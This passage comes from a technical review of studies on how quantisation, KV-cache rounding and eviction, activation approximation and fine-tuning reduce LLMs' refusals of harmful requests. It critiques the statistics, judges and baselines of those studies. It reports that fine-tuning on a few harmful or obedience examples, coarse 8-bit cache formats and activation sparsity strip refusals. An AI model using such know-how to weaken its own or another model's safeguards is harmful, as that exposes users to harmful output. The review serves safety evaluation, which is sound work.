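Chen and colleagues conclude that every quantisation technique they tried weakens safety, and that 4 bits is worse than 8. Their figures support both conclusions, but the difference between 8 and 4 bits is small compared with the overall loss of safety. In every row, at least 80% of that loss had already happened at 8 bits, where ordinary rounding changes the weights by less than 1% of their size. The fine-tuning on ten conversations is therefore a more likely cause than the rounding. Bach and colleagues also found that harmless fine-tuning shrank the safety margins of the models they tested. Chen and colleagues didn't test a full-precision model fine-tuned on the same ten conversations, which would have separated the two causes.

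With harmful examples, the 4-bit Llama model fulfilled between 71% and 85% of the requests and the Gemma model between 53% and 70%, depending on the method and the examples. This result is mostly about fine-tuning, and it resembles what Qi and colleagues saw when they trained Llama 2 on harmful answers. It still matters to anyone who downloads a quantised model from a stranger, because they can't tell from the bit count what data went into it.

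AWQ involves no such training, so Chen and colleagues tested it differently, with the model choosing its words more randomly. Under this sampling, AWQ raised the Llama model's rate from 29.8% to 42.4% at 4 bits, and by 9 points at 8 bits. Gemma's rate rose from 9.4% to 17.9% at 4 bits. The paper's results table lists the 42.4% beside the figures above, with 0.3% as the baseline, but the right baseline is 29.8% because it was measured under the same random sampling.

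The 9-point increase at 8 bits is larger than the previous section's estimate of rounding error would suggest. Part of this may be due to random sampling, which can expose a drop in the probability of refusal that a test of the most likely answer misses. But here too, 8 bits did nearly as much damage as 4 bits, which the size of the rounding errors doesn't explain.

### Whether quantisation-aware training does more harm

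Al Hakim and colleagues write that earlier work "consistently indicates" that quantisation-aware training degrades safety, but that the results for post-training quantisation are inconclusive. They cite four papers for this, only one of which tested quantisation-aware training.

Kumar and colleagues tested GGUF files made by post-training quantisation. Belkhiter and colleagues tested GPTQ and AWQ, but mislabelled AWQ, a post-training method, as quantisation-aware training. Chen and colleagues repeated the mistake when they described that paper as covering one post-training method and one quantisation-aware method. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested four post-training methods and listed quantisation-aware training as future work.

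Chen and colleagues concluded the opposite, that quantisation-aware training generally preserves more safety, provided that the training data are harmless. Their table only partly supports this. LLM-QAT had the lowest harmful-compliance rates and QLoRA the highest, with AQLM, a post-training method, in between. Counting QLoRA as quantisation-aware training is also questionable, since it trains only the adapter and keeps the original weights fixed.

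The papers cited for the claim that quantisation-aware training harms safety more don't give it good support. One favourable result for LLM-QAT, on two models from 2023 and 2024, isn't enough to establish the reverse either. Whether such training preserves refusals probably depends on whether its data include examples of them.

### Two surveys with opposite results

The largest recent test had fairly reassuring results. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) compared nine chat models from six families at full precision, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. It also varied the temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks each next word, across six values from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged the resulting 322,000 or so answers, roughly 2,000 for each combination of model, precision and temperature.

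At 4 bits, harmful compliance stayed level or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantisation, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Higher temperature and quantisation did not systematically amplify each other's effects. Prasad and Pal conclude that standard 8-bit and 4-bit versions of strongly safety-trained models can be reasonable choices.

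*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), published in the same month, reports much worse figures for the same two methods. Kadadekar studied six models with between 1 and 7 billion weights to find out whether a developer could skip safety tests when a quantised model still writes good answers. He counted the cases in which refusals fell by at least 10 percentage points although answer quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved.

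| Format | Models tested | Refusals fell but quality held | Largest change in refusal rate, by a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8 bits | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| GGUF, 6 bits | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| GGUF, 5 bits | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 6 | 2 (1 borderline) | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
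| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The GGUF rows match the predictions from rounding error almost exactly, with next to no change down to 4 bits and growing losses below that. The AWQ and GPTQ rows show much larger losses than rounding error predicts, although these formats also store weights in about 4 bits. On the study's main refusal score, Llama 3.2 1B lost 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, and Llama 3.2 3B lost 23 and 21 respectively. The 4-bit GGUF versions of both models hardly changed, so the number of bits can't explain the difference.

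AWQ and GPTQ may really be worse for refusals, because the sample text they use seldom contains refusals. But the test set-up is also suspect, because measured answer quality rose by more than 8 points in the two worst cases, and rounding has no obvious way to improve a model that much. Kadadekar added the AWQ and GPTQ models to an existing set of GGUF results. A different system prompt or chat template in the second round of testing, if there was one, could have shifted both the refusal and quality scores. The system prompt had a large effect in Peng and colleagues' experiments.

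Kadadekar also examined the internals of 17 full-precision, AWQ and GPTQ models and found that quantisation barely changed the refusal direction. Its cosine similarity to the original direction, which is 1 for identical directions, stayed above 0.97 in every quantised model, including those that had stopped refusing. The neurons that responded most to harmful requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others. But this was true of the models generally, so it could not be used to identify the ones that had stopped refusing.

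The wording of refusals was a better guide. Across all the quantised versions, refusal openings tended to become more varied in the models that lost the most refusals (correlation −0.78). This is consistent with Qi and colleagues' argument that safety training mostly teaches a model a few stock openings. Kadadekar turned the observation into a screening score that flagged all ten of the worrying cases in the table and cleared about half of the quantised versions. The score's weights and cut-offs come from those same models, so it would need recalibrating before use elsewhere.

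### Sampling error and broken answers

Agnihotri and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B, a more recent model, with 300 requests from each of two safety benchmarks. SORRY-Bench contains requests that a model should refuse, and DeceptionBench measures how readily a model complies with requests to deceive. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the answers.

| | BF16 | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
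| SORRY-Bench, requests fulfilled | 14.67% | 13.33% | 11.00% | 19.00% |
| DeceptionBench, deception rate | 42.67% | 47.00% | 45.33% | 53.67% |

Agnihotri and colleagues read the INT4 column as evidence of weaker safeguards on both tests. Whether it is depends on how much the rates would vary by chance. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n requests, the approximate 95% margin on their difference is

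margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With p₁ = 0.1467, p₂ = 0.19 and n = 300, the two terms under the root are 0.00042 and 0.00051. The square root of their sum is 0.0305, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.0 percentage points. The observed rise of 4.3 points, or 13 more requests out of 300, is within that margin, so it may be due to chance. For deception, the margin is about 8 points and the rise was 11, which chance alone would seldom produce. But this is the largest safety change among twelve comparisons in the same results. If quantisation had no effect, the chance of at least one gap this unusual among twelve would be roughly 8%.

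The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, although both versions of the model received the same requests. If exactly 13 answers had changed, all from refusal to compliance, a split that lopsided would happen by chance about once in 4,000 times, and the small rise on SORRY-Bench would be convincing after all. If the INT4 model had instead newly fulfilled 40 requests and newly refused 27, the total would have risen by the same 13, but an imbalance at least that large would happen by chance about one time in seven. Because the totals are the same in both cases, studies of quantisation should report how many answers changed in each direction.

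A second measurement in the same paper makes it more likely that the effect on SORRY-Bench is real. Before testing a jailbreak, Agnihotri and colleagues gave the same 4B model 426 plain SORRY-Bench requests and scored its responses with the benchmark's own judge. The rate rose from 35.92% at full precision to 44.13% at INT4, an increase of 8.2 points with a margin of error of 6.6 points.

The smaller Qwen3 1.7B seems to have fared much worse. With 450 requests, its SORRY-Bench rate went from 56.67% at BF16 to 59.78% at INT8, 60.22% with AWQ and 77.56% at INT4. A rise of 21 points is far beyond sampling error. But the INT4 model was also falling apart. Its score on a programming test fell from 41% to 9%, and 42% of its SORRY-Bench answers were incoherent, compared with 3% at full precision. (An answer counted as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats.)

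These figures put a limit on how much real harm the extra compliance can represent. At INT4, 189 of the 450 answers were incoherent, which leaves 261 coherent ones. Even if every one of those 261 had been harmful, only 58% of requests would have received a coherent harmful answer. At full precision the judge counted 255 answers as harmful and at most 14 of them could have been incoherent, so the share was at least 54%. Coherent harmful answers therefore rose by 4 or 5 points at most, and may well have become rarer. Most of the apparent loss of safety in this model was a loss of the ability to write. (A repetitive answer can still contain something harmful, so the limit is approximate.)

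### Differences between models, methods and judges

Within a model family, safety results worsened more for the smaller models. Qwen3 1.7B's measured rate rose by 21 points at INT4 and Qwen3 4B's by 4. In Kadadekar's tests, Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate fell by about three times as many points as the 3B version's. But much of the 1.7B increase came from broken text, and the Llama comparison depends on the doubtful AWQ and GPTQ runs. The models quantised by Kumar, Chen, Kharinaev, Kadadekar, Agnihotri and their colleagues all have about 8 billion weights or fewer, so we can't tell from these results whether the trend continues in much larger models.

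Strong safety training before quantisation seems to help, as the safety basin would suggest, and SmolLM3-3B is the best example of what happens without it. But strong training doesn't guarantee a small loss of safety. Kharinaev and colleagues put 1,067 difficult requests to Llama 3.1 8B and to Mistral 7B v0.2, which they treat as having no safety alignment. The table gives the share of answers that a model judge rated safe.

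| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK, which leaves the most sensitive parts of the model unrounded, preserved safety better than any other 4-bit method on Llama but worse than any other on Mistral. AWQ and 4-bit QuIP# reduced the safety of Llama, the better-trained model, more than that of Mistral. Llama also kept more of its safety with AQLM at 2 bits than with QuIP# at 4. The tests used over a thousand requests, so the margins of error are only 2 to 3 points and most of these differences are real. A user can't predict a quantised model's safety from its bit count, and a method's good result on one model is weak evidence that it will preserve safety on another.

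Differences between judges account for another large part of the disagreement. Qwen3 4B's full-precision rate was 14.67% in one measurement and 35.92% in the other, a much wider gap than any effect of quantisation on that model. Agnihotri and colleagues attribute the gap to the change of judge. In Kadadekar's data, a keyword rule and a model judge differed by 65 points on the refusal rate of a single 4-bit Mistral model. Two competent model judges can agree much more closely. When Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of that study's answers, it matched the first judge on 89.9% of them, and all ten worrying cases remained. Both judges could still have made the same mistakes, since no people checked the labels.

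Kharinaev and colleagues had five linguists sort answers from four versions of Llama 3.1 into safe, unsafe, ambiguous and broken (gibberish or repeated text). The linguists rated 90.6% of the original model's answers safe, 7.4% unsafe and 0.7% broken. With 2-bit QuIP#, the figures were 78.8%, 13.5% and 6.3%, so broken answers account for nearly half of the fall in safe answers. If a judge can only label answers safe or unsafe, counting the broken ones as unsafe would roughly double the measured rise in unsafe answers, while counting them as safe would hide about half of the fall in safe answers.

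Safety results also depend on the form of the test. Kharinaev and colleagues also gave their models SafetyBench, which asks multiple-choice questions about safety. An abliterated version of Llama 3.1 scored 73.9%, the same as the original. When both models had to write answers to the difficult requests, 63% of the abliterated model's answers were safe, compared with 93% of the original's. A quantised model could therefore pass a multiple-choice safety test after losing many of its refusals, because recognising the right answer and declining to help are different skills.

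### Answers that change behind a steady average

An average score can hide changes in individual answers, even with a good judge and a large set of requests. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tracked individual answers instead. They studied social bias rather than refusal, but the behaviour is similar because fine-tuning has taught the model to hold back in both cases. They used 12,148 questions from BBQ, a bias benchmark. Each question describes a situation involving people from different groups and asks something the description doesn't settle, so the right answer is always that one cannot tell.

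Rath and Maliakkal asked each of three models every question five times at each precision (full, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits), which gave 911,100 answers. They then took the questions on which a model never chose the stereotyped answer at full precision, and counted those on which it did at least once after quantisation. The table shows these counts alongside the rise in perplexity.

| | Perplexity, 4 bits | Newly stereotyped, 4 bits | Perplexity, 3 bits | Newly stereotyped, 3 bits |
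|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +4.0% | 2.2% | +27.5% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | +2.8% | 5.6% | +10.2% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +10.5% | 3.4% | +83.3% | 21.1% |

Perplexity was a poor guide to which model had changed most. Mistral had the smallest rise in perplexity at 4 bits and the most newly stereotyped answers. At 3 bits its perplexity rose about as much as Phi's had at 4 bits, but five times as large a share of its answers had changed. (The paper's abstract puts the rise in perplexity at 4 bits below 3% for all three models, which its own results contradict.)

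Across the three models, the average share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% at full precision to 24.2% at 3 bits. That rise is the net result of changes in both directions. Among questions that had almost always drawn stereotyped answers, the share fell from 96% to 71% after rounding, but a larger number of questions drew them more often.

Because the models picked their words with some randomness, asking the full-precision model again would also have produced a few new stereotypes. Rath and Maliakkal don't report such a repeat, but their 8-bit results are a fair substitute because 8-bit rounding changes so little. Only 0.1% to 0.9% of the answers changed at 8 bits, and the 4-bit figures are several times higher. At 3 bits, the paper's averages imply that questions whose answers changed at all then drew the stereotyped answer about nine times in ten.

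*QuantiBias* (2026) found that quantisation left refusal and multiple-choice bias scores unchanged across eight benchmarks, but these standard tests don't measure the bias a model shows when it writes freely. The paper attributes the problem to the sample text used in quantisation, which contains no information about bias and so gives the software no basis for protecting the weights that affect it. The unchanged multiple-choice scores are consistent with Rath and Maliakkal's findings, since an average can hold steady while many answers change.

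A model's refusals can change between runs even without quantisation. *The Instability of Safety (2025)* tested four models repeatedly on 876 harmful prompts with different random seeds. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with inconsistent outcomes was 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Prasad and Pal found that raising the temperature to 1 pushed the rate of changed decisions as high as 53% in their most vulnerable models, even where the average rate of harmful answers moved only modestly. If a quantised model reverses a tenth of its parent's refusals at temperature 1, quantisation may not be the cause. To find out, testers would have to run the parent twice and count how often its decisions change.

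## Compressing activations and the key–value cache

The experiments so far rounded a model's weights. A server can also compress the activations that the model computes as it runs, without changing the stored weights. Two companies can therefore run the same file and get different refusals from it.

Servers often compress the key–value cache, which is part of the activations. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. It uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value to pass information to them. Keeping both lists in memory saves recomputing them for each new token, but the cache grows with the text. For Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token, so 128,000 tokens need about 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the weights. Rounding the cache to 4 bits cuts this to about 4 gigabytes.

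### Cache rounding in eleven models

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, kept the weights of eleven chat models at full precision and rounded only the cache. WildGuard, a model judge, classified each answer as a refusal or compliance. The table gives harmful-compliance rates on the 520 requests in AdvBench. The last column gives perplexity, as a multiple of its original value, when harmful compliance first clearly increased.

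| Model | Original | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | Perplexity at first clear increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.0% | 90.0% | 80.6% | 79.8% | × 6,900 (4 bits) |
| DeepSeek 7B | 6.2% | 8.1% | 52.3% | 85.6% | × 9 (3 bits) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.1% | 6.5% | 44.2% | 98.1% | × 5 (3 bits) |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 8.1% | 11.5% | 25.4% | 83.1% | × 1.3 (3 bits) |
| Mistral 7B | 36.9% | 38.1% | 36.5% | 82.3% | × 27 (2 bits) |
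| Mixtral 8x7B | 27.3% | 27.3% | 22.5% | 93.5% | × 107 (2 bits) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.9% | 5.6% | 3.7% | 59.4% | × 254 (2 bits) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 91.9% | × 335 (2 bits) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 50.8% | × 10 (2 bits) |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 5.2% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 87.1% | × 3,900 (2 bits) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 98.5% | × 2,700 (2 bits) |

At 8 bits, no model's rate changed by more than 0.6 points. Below that, the models failed at very different precisions. Qwen2.5 7B was the most fragile. On a smaller set of requests, it complied with 5 of the 18 it had originally refused when tested at 6 bits, and with 15 of them at 5 bits. Larger size seems to help. At 3 bits, the 72B Qwen model and the 34B Yi model kept nearly all their refusals, while smaller models in the same families lost many. The tests of weight rounding could not show this effect because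 they covered only small models. At 2 bits, every model failed badly.

In Xu and colleagues' own figures, a rise in perplexity usually reveals this collapse, although they call it "silent" because they argue that perplexity doesn't reveal it. Except in Yi-1.5 9B, perplexity had risen about fivefold or more by the time harmful compliance clearly increased, so anybody who checked it would have rejected the setting.

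Their main example of a silent failure is Mistral 7B with its cache rounded to 4 bits. Its perplexity was only 3% above the original's, but it complied with 15.2% of the requests it had previously refused. Its overall harmful-compliance rate barely moved, because it newly complied with 50 requests and newly refused 44, a difference that could easily be chance. Rounding the cache therefore changed many of Mistral's borderline decisions without making the model noticeably less safe.

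The Qwen result has a different problem, because the 7B model was probably so damaged at 4 bits that the judge could not classify its text sensibly. It apparently fulfilled 90% of harmful requests, yet in another test, XSTest, it refused 97% of harmless ones, up from 5% before rounding. Its score for following formatting instructions fell from 69.5% to 16.6%. Xu and colleagues report almost the same loss of refusals using human labellers, who counted garbled answers as refusals. But they labelled only 200 answers from four models, which is too few to yield some of the rates in that comparison, such as 1.0% for Llama 3.1.

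Xu and colleagues got a result that is more worrying in practice when they ran Qwen2.5 7B in vLLM, a widely used serving program, with its cache in two 8-bit floating-point formats. These formats space their values unevenly, and the coarser one can store only four values from 1 up to 2 (1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75). Out of 100 harmful requests, the model refused 99 with a full-precision cache, 93 with the finer format and 69 with the coarser one. With evenly spaced 8-bit values, it had lost almost no refusals on AdvBench. So a server's "8-bit cache" may be much less precise than the name suggests.

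### Large channels and a shared grid

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to where in the cache each model stores the information it needs to refuse. A channel is one position in a key or value list. A few channels hold unusually large numbers. If all channels share a rounding grid, these numbers set its step size, just as a single extreme weight does when weights share a grid.

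Suppose one channel ranges from 0 to 15 and another, which helps the model refuse, ranges from 0 to 1. A shared 4-bit grid has 15 gaps, so its step is 1. If the refusal channel is 0.2 for a harmless request and 0.4 for a harmful one, both values round to 0 and the difference disappears. If the refusal channel has its own 4-bit grid, the step is 1/15 and the grid represents both values exactly.

If the refusal channel is the large one, the shared grid already gives it all 16 values, so a separate grid changes nothing. If the model still stops refusing, 4 bits are too few for that channel.

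For rounding error, the argument has an exact form. If R is the range of the widest channel and R_c is the range of channel c, separate grids remove this share of the squared error in the refusal channels:

share removed = 1 − (average of R_c² over the refusal channels) / R²

In the first case, this is 1 − (1/15)², or 99.6%. For a refusal channel with a range of 14, it is only 13%. The formula covers only rounding error, and finding out how that error affects refusals requires an experiment.

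Xu and colleagues found the layer in each model where 3-bit rounding did the most damage, and compared a grid shared by all channels with a separate grid for each. In DeepSeek 7B, separate grids cut the share of refusals lost from 33.3% to 4.2%. In Qwen2.5 7B, they cut it only from 68.8% to 31.2%. The researchers call this relative drop the per-channel reduction, which is 87.5% for DeepSeek and 54.5% for Qwen.

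In a second experiment on Qwen, rounding only the largest 5% of channels in that layer lost 31.2% of refusals, compared with 6.2% for a random 5%. The large channels therefore matter for refusal in this model. But rounding all the other channels lost 50.0%, so Qwen is a mixture of the two cases. None of the eleven models is a clear example of the second case, which Xu and colleagues place at reductions below 30%. The lowest reduction they report is 40%, from one of two measurements of Mixtral 8x7B (the other gave 89%).

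The index is a weak guide to how much a model will gain. KIVI, a published method that gives each key channel its own grid, reduced the loss of refusals at 2 bits in all eight models that Xu and colleagues tested. Gemma 2 9B has the highest index, and its loss fell from 91.8% to 2.9%. DeepSeek has the second-highest index but improved the least, with its loss falling from 85.3% to 66.4%. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the index and the proportion of the loss that KIVI prevented is only 0.14. Xu and colleagues say the index correctly predicted the direction of every change, but that was easy because KIVI made no model worse.

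The results for rotation support the argument better. Rotation mixes the channels before rounding, which spreads the large values across all of them. It should help if refusal depends on small channels and may hurt if refusal depends on large ones. At 2 bits, the gains from rotation for four models followed the order of their indices exactly, from Gemma, which lost no refusals after rotation, to Qwen, which got worse. But four models is a small sample, and Qwen was already broken at 2 bits.

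Separate grids can also be insufficient because refusal depends on many layers. Yi-1.5 9B has 48 layers, and rounding any one of 33 of them removed over 10% of refusals, so repairing a single layer would do little.

### The thousandfold claim

Xu and colleagues also claim that the part of the activations that carries refusal is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding noise than the activations as a whole. Let α be the average signal energy per dimension in the refusal directions, divided by the average over all dimensions. If rounding adds equal noise in every direction, then

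signal-to-noise ratio for refusal = α × overall signal-to-noise ratio

With α = 0.001, refusal is 1,000 times more exposed. The algebra is correct, but the result depends entirely on α. Xu and colleagues assume a value between 0.001 and 0.01, which would fit the gap they see between lost refusals and steady perplexity. The thousandfold figure could therefore explain the gap, but an assumed value isn't evidence that it does. Their derivation also shows that relying on only a few directions doesn't by itself make refusal fragile, because if those directions carry average energy, α is 1 and refusal is exactly as exposed as everything else.

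In the closest measurement, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the 3-bit rounding error lay along the refusal direction at the most sensitive layer of Qwen2.5 7B and of Mistral 7B. It was 7.50 in Qwen and 0.91 in Mistral, a ratio of about 8, mostly because Qwen's total error was 4.5 times as large (131.7 against 29.2). The part along the refusal direction was 5.7% of the error's length in Qwen and 3.1% in Mistral. These figures help to explain why Qwen fails sooner than Mistral, but they don't test the thousandfold claim, which is about refusal compared with the rest of the same model's activations.

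### Discarding cache entries

Some servers shrink the cache by discarding entries for tokens that seem less important. This can remove safety instructions that the operator put at the start of the conversation. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) measured leaks of such instructions and found that compression harms some instructions far more than others. *AnchorKV* (2026) reports that discarding entries by itself makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

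When harmful requests are plainly worded, part of the apparent drop in refusals comes from how refusals are scored. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put 2,048 tokens of harmless filler before each of 200 harmful requests, then discarded about 70% of the cache. Qwen2.5 3B's refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when scored by a keyword rule, but was 99.0% before and 99.5% after when scored by HarmBench's classifier. A human annotator agreed with the classifier on 53 of the 56 answers that the two methods scored differently. The model still declined to help, but in less standard words. For Llama 3.2 3B, the keyword score fell from 96% to 39%, while the classifier score stayed at 100%.

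The result was less reassuring on 200 prompts from HarmBench itself, where Qwen's refusal rate, as judged by the classifier, fell from 97.0% to 92.5%. The keyword gap disappeared when Chen and colleagues left out the filler or used SnapKV, which keeps the entries that receive the most attention.

### Approximating other activations

In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested seven ways of approximating activations on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping its weights at full precision. Several of the researchers also worked on *Q-resafe*. Four of the techniques replace complicated functions with polynomials, which makes it practical to run a model on encrypted data. TEAL sets the smallest activations to zero so that the server can skip the matching weights. SmoothQuant and OmniQuant round activations to fewer bits. The researchers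 used the 520 AdvBench requests without jailbreaks, so what they call attack success rates are harmful-compliance rates.

| Technique | Perplexity | Harmful-compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.05 | 0.2% |
| Polynomials (four methods) | 11.28 to 43.74 | 20.6% to 58.1% |
| TEAL, 10% set to zero | 8.05 | 5.0% |
| TEAL, 25% set to zero | 8.09 | 28.9% |
| TEAL, 50% set to zero | 8.57 | 57.1% |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 9.56 | 41.9% |
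| SmoothQuant, 4 bits | 10.35 | 55.2% |
| OmniQuant, 8 bits | 9.85 | 33.5% |
| OmniQuant, 4 bits | 10.79 | 47.1% |

The TEAL results are much better evidence of a silent failure than the results for Mistral's rounded cache. With a quarter of the activations set to zero, perplexity rose by 0.5%, but the model fulfilled more than a quarter of the harmful requests. With 90% set to zero, perplexity exceeded 200 and the model fulfilled almost no harmful requests because it could no longer write coherent text.

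The rounding rows are harder to believe. Rounding errors should be about 17 times larger at 4 bits than at 8. But Zhang and colleagues report that SmoothQuant's typical error, measured where activations enter the larger half of each layer, grew only from 0.027 to 0.035. Much of the 8-bit error therefore probably came from something other than rounding. *Q-resafe* reports the same odd pattern, with nearly as much damage at 8 bits as at 4.

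Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to the activations of ten models and increased it until harmful compliance peaked. Their headline figure is Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 0.2% to 69.2%, which they describe as having almost no impact on usefulness, although the model's perplexity rose from 8.05 to 14.79. The noise was also larger than any of the four polynomial methods or the two rounding methods produced at the same point. Results from other models support the claim about usefulness better. Llama 2 7B's compliance rose from 1.3% to 56.7% while its perplexity rose from 7.84 to 7.91, and Qwen2.5 32B's compliance rose from 0% to 37.5% while its perplexity rose from 5.74 to 5.81. These are all worst cases, because Zhang and colleagues picked the most damaging noise level for each model.

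Even so, the Llama 2 result complicates the safety basin finding that this model kept refusing after moderate random changes to its weights. Activation noise that wasn't aimed at refusal still removed many refusals before it visibly harmed the model's text. The two experiments measure noise on different scales, so we can't tell whether activations are more sensitive than weights or this noise was simply larger.

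Noise did most of its harm in the first four to seven layers and little when confined to later ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early errors make harmful requests hard for later layers to distinguish from harmless ones. In Llama 2 7B's first layer, the average cosine similarity between harmful requests fell from 0.52 to 0.40, and their representations spread into the region occupied by harmless ones. The cache experiments only partly confirm that early layers are the most sensitive. The most sensitive layer was among the first four in Qwen2.5 7B, DeepSeek and Llama 3.1, but it was the thirteenth in Phi-3.5-mini, although Zhang and colleagues attribute the harm in that model to the first four layers too.

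### Testing the model as people run it

These results show that a model's behaviour depends on how it is run as well as on its rounded weights. Someone who finds that a 4-bit model still refuses has learned little about how it behaves on a server that also uses a floating-point cache or skips small activations. The safest course is to repeat the refusal test with the server's actual settings, including its usual text length, and to check that the answers still make sense.

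It is much less certain how often such settings cause harm in practice. The two main studies show that compressing activations can remove refusals, but all except one of their main models date from 2023 or 2024, and the vLLM test covered a single fragile model. Their results for 8-bit rounding also differ widely. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same 520 requests, an 8-bit cache raised harmful compliance by 0.2 points, while 8-bit activations raised it by at least 33 points. Some of the gap may arise because the cache and the other activations play different roles, but nobody has tested both on one model with the same software and judge.

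## Safety loss from fine-tuning the parent models

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals before anyone merges or quantises it. Most merged models have fine-tuned parents, and many quantised files contain somebody's fine-tune instead of the developer's release. A tester who compares such a file with the original release measures the safety loss from fine-tuning and quantisation together, and may attribute all of it to quantisation. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that nothing ensures that anyone evaluates these derived models before use, so the loss from fine-tuning can easily go unnoticed.

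### Separating the two losses

A tester can measure the safety losses from fine-tuning and quantisation separately by giving the same harmful requests to the original model, the fine-tuned parent and the quantised child. If, for example, the three fulfil 2%, 12% and 15% of the requests, fine-tuning accounts for 10 points of the 13-point increase and quantisation for the other 3. The system prompt, chat template and judge must stay the same, because changing any of them could also change these percentages.

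A fourth test should measure the original model quantised in the same way. If quantisation lowers the parent's score by 3 points but doesn't lower the original's, fine-tuning has made the model easier to damage. For a merge, every parent needs its own test, since a single parent with few refusals could explain the merged model's weak safety.

Each test also needs repeating. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, and tested them five times at each stage. One model refused a request and scolded the user in one run, but made racist remarks about international students in another.

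### Harmful examples in the training data

The best-known result on fine-tuning comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, on ten harmful examples. According to Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, the model's harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 91.8%. A second set of examples, which encouraged obedience but contained nothing openly harmful, produced a rate of 87.3%. Le calls this benign fine-tuning, although few ordinary developers would train on such data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) summarises a third finding that is more relevant to those developers. The model also refused less after training on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers.

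Developers can also include harmful examples by accident, because they seldom read all of a large dataset. Two recent papers measured how a small share of harmful examples affects the chat version of Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 training examples in total. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) mixed harmful examples into the Alpaca dataset. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to harmful requests after fine-tuning.

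| Harmful share of training data | Yang and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 16.4% | 40.4% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 44.2% |
| 15% | 24.4% | 48.1% |
| 20% | 46.8% | 51.0% |

The two columns differ a lot, probably because the training data and tests differed. In both, one harmful example in twenty was enough to raise the rate several-fold.

Tan and colleagues also looked at where in the model refusals form. They decoded each layer's activations directly into words and searched these for refusal phrases. In the original chat model, refusals appeared for nearly all harmful requests from about layer 20 onwards. After fine-tuning with a larger share of harmful data, refusals appeared for fewer than 20% of requests even at layer 30.

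### Harmless fine-tuning of newer models

When the fine-tuning data are entirely harmless, the results depend heavily on which examples are used. Bach and colleagues trained two models from 2024 on 3,000 examples from Dolly, chosen either at random, for having the largest gradients (those that call for the largest corrections to the weights), or for having middling gradients. The table shows harmful-compliance rates on AdvBench.

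| | Before | Random | Largest corrections | Middling corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.1% | 12.7% | 18.4% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 9.8% | 15.1% | 4.9% |

The most damaging examples were mostly classification tasks and factual questions with very short answers. Chat models tend to answer at length, so training one to reply in a word or two requires a large change. Refusals depend on the first few words of an answer, so training that changes how a model begins its answers could plausibly disrupt refusals, whatever the subject of the training examples.

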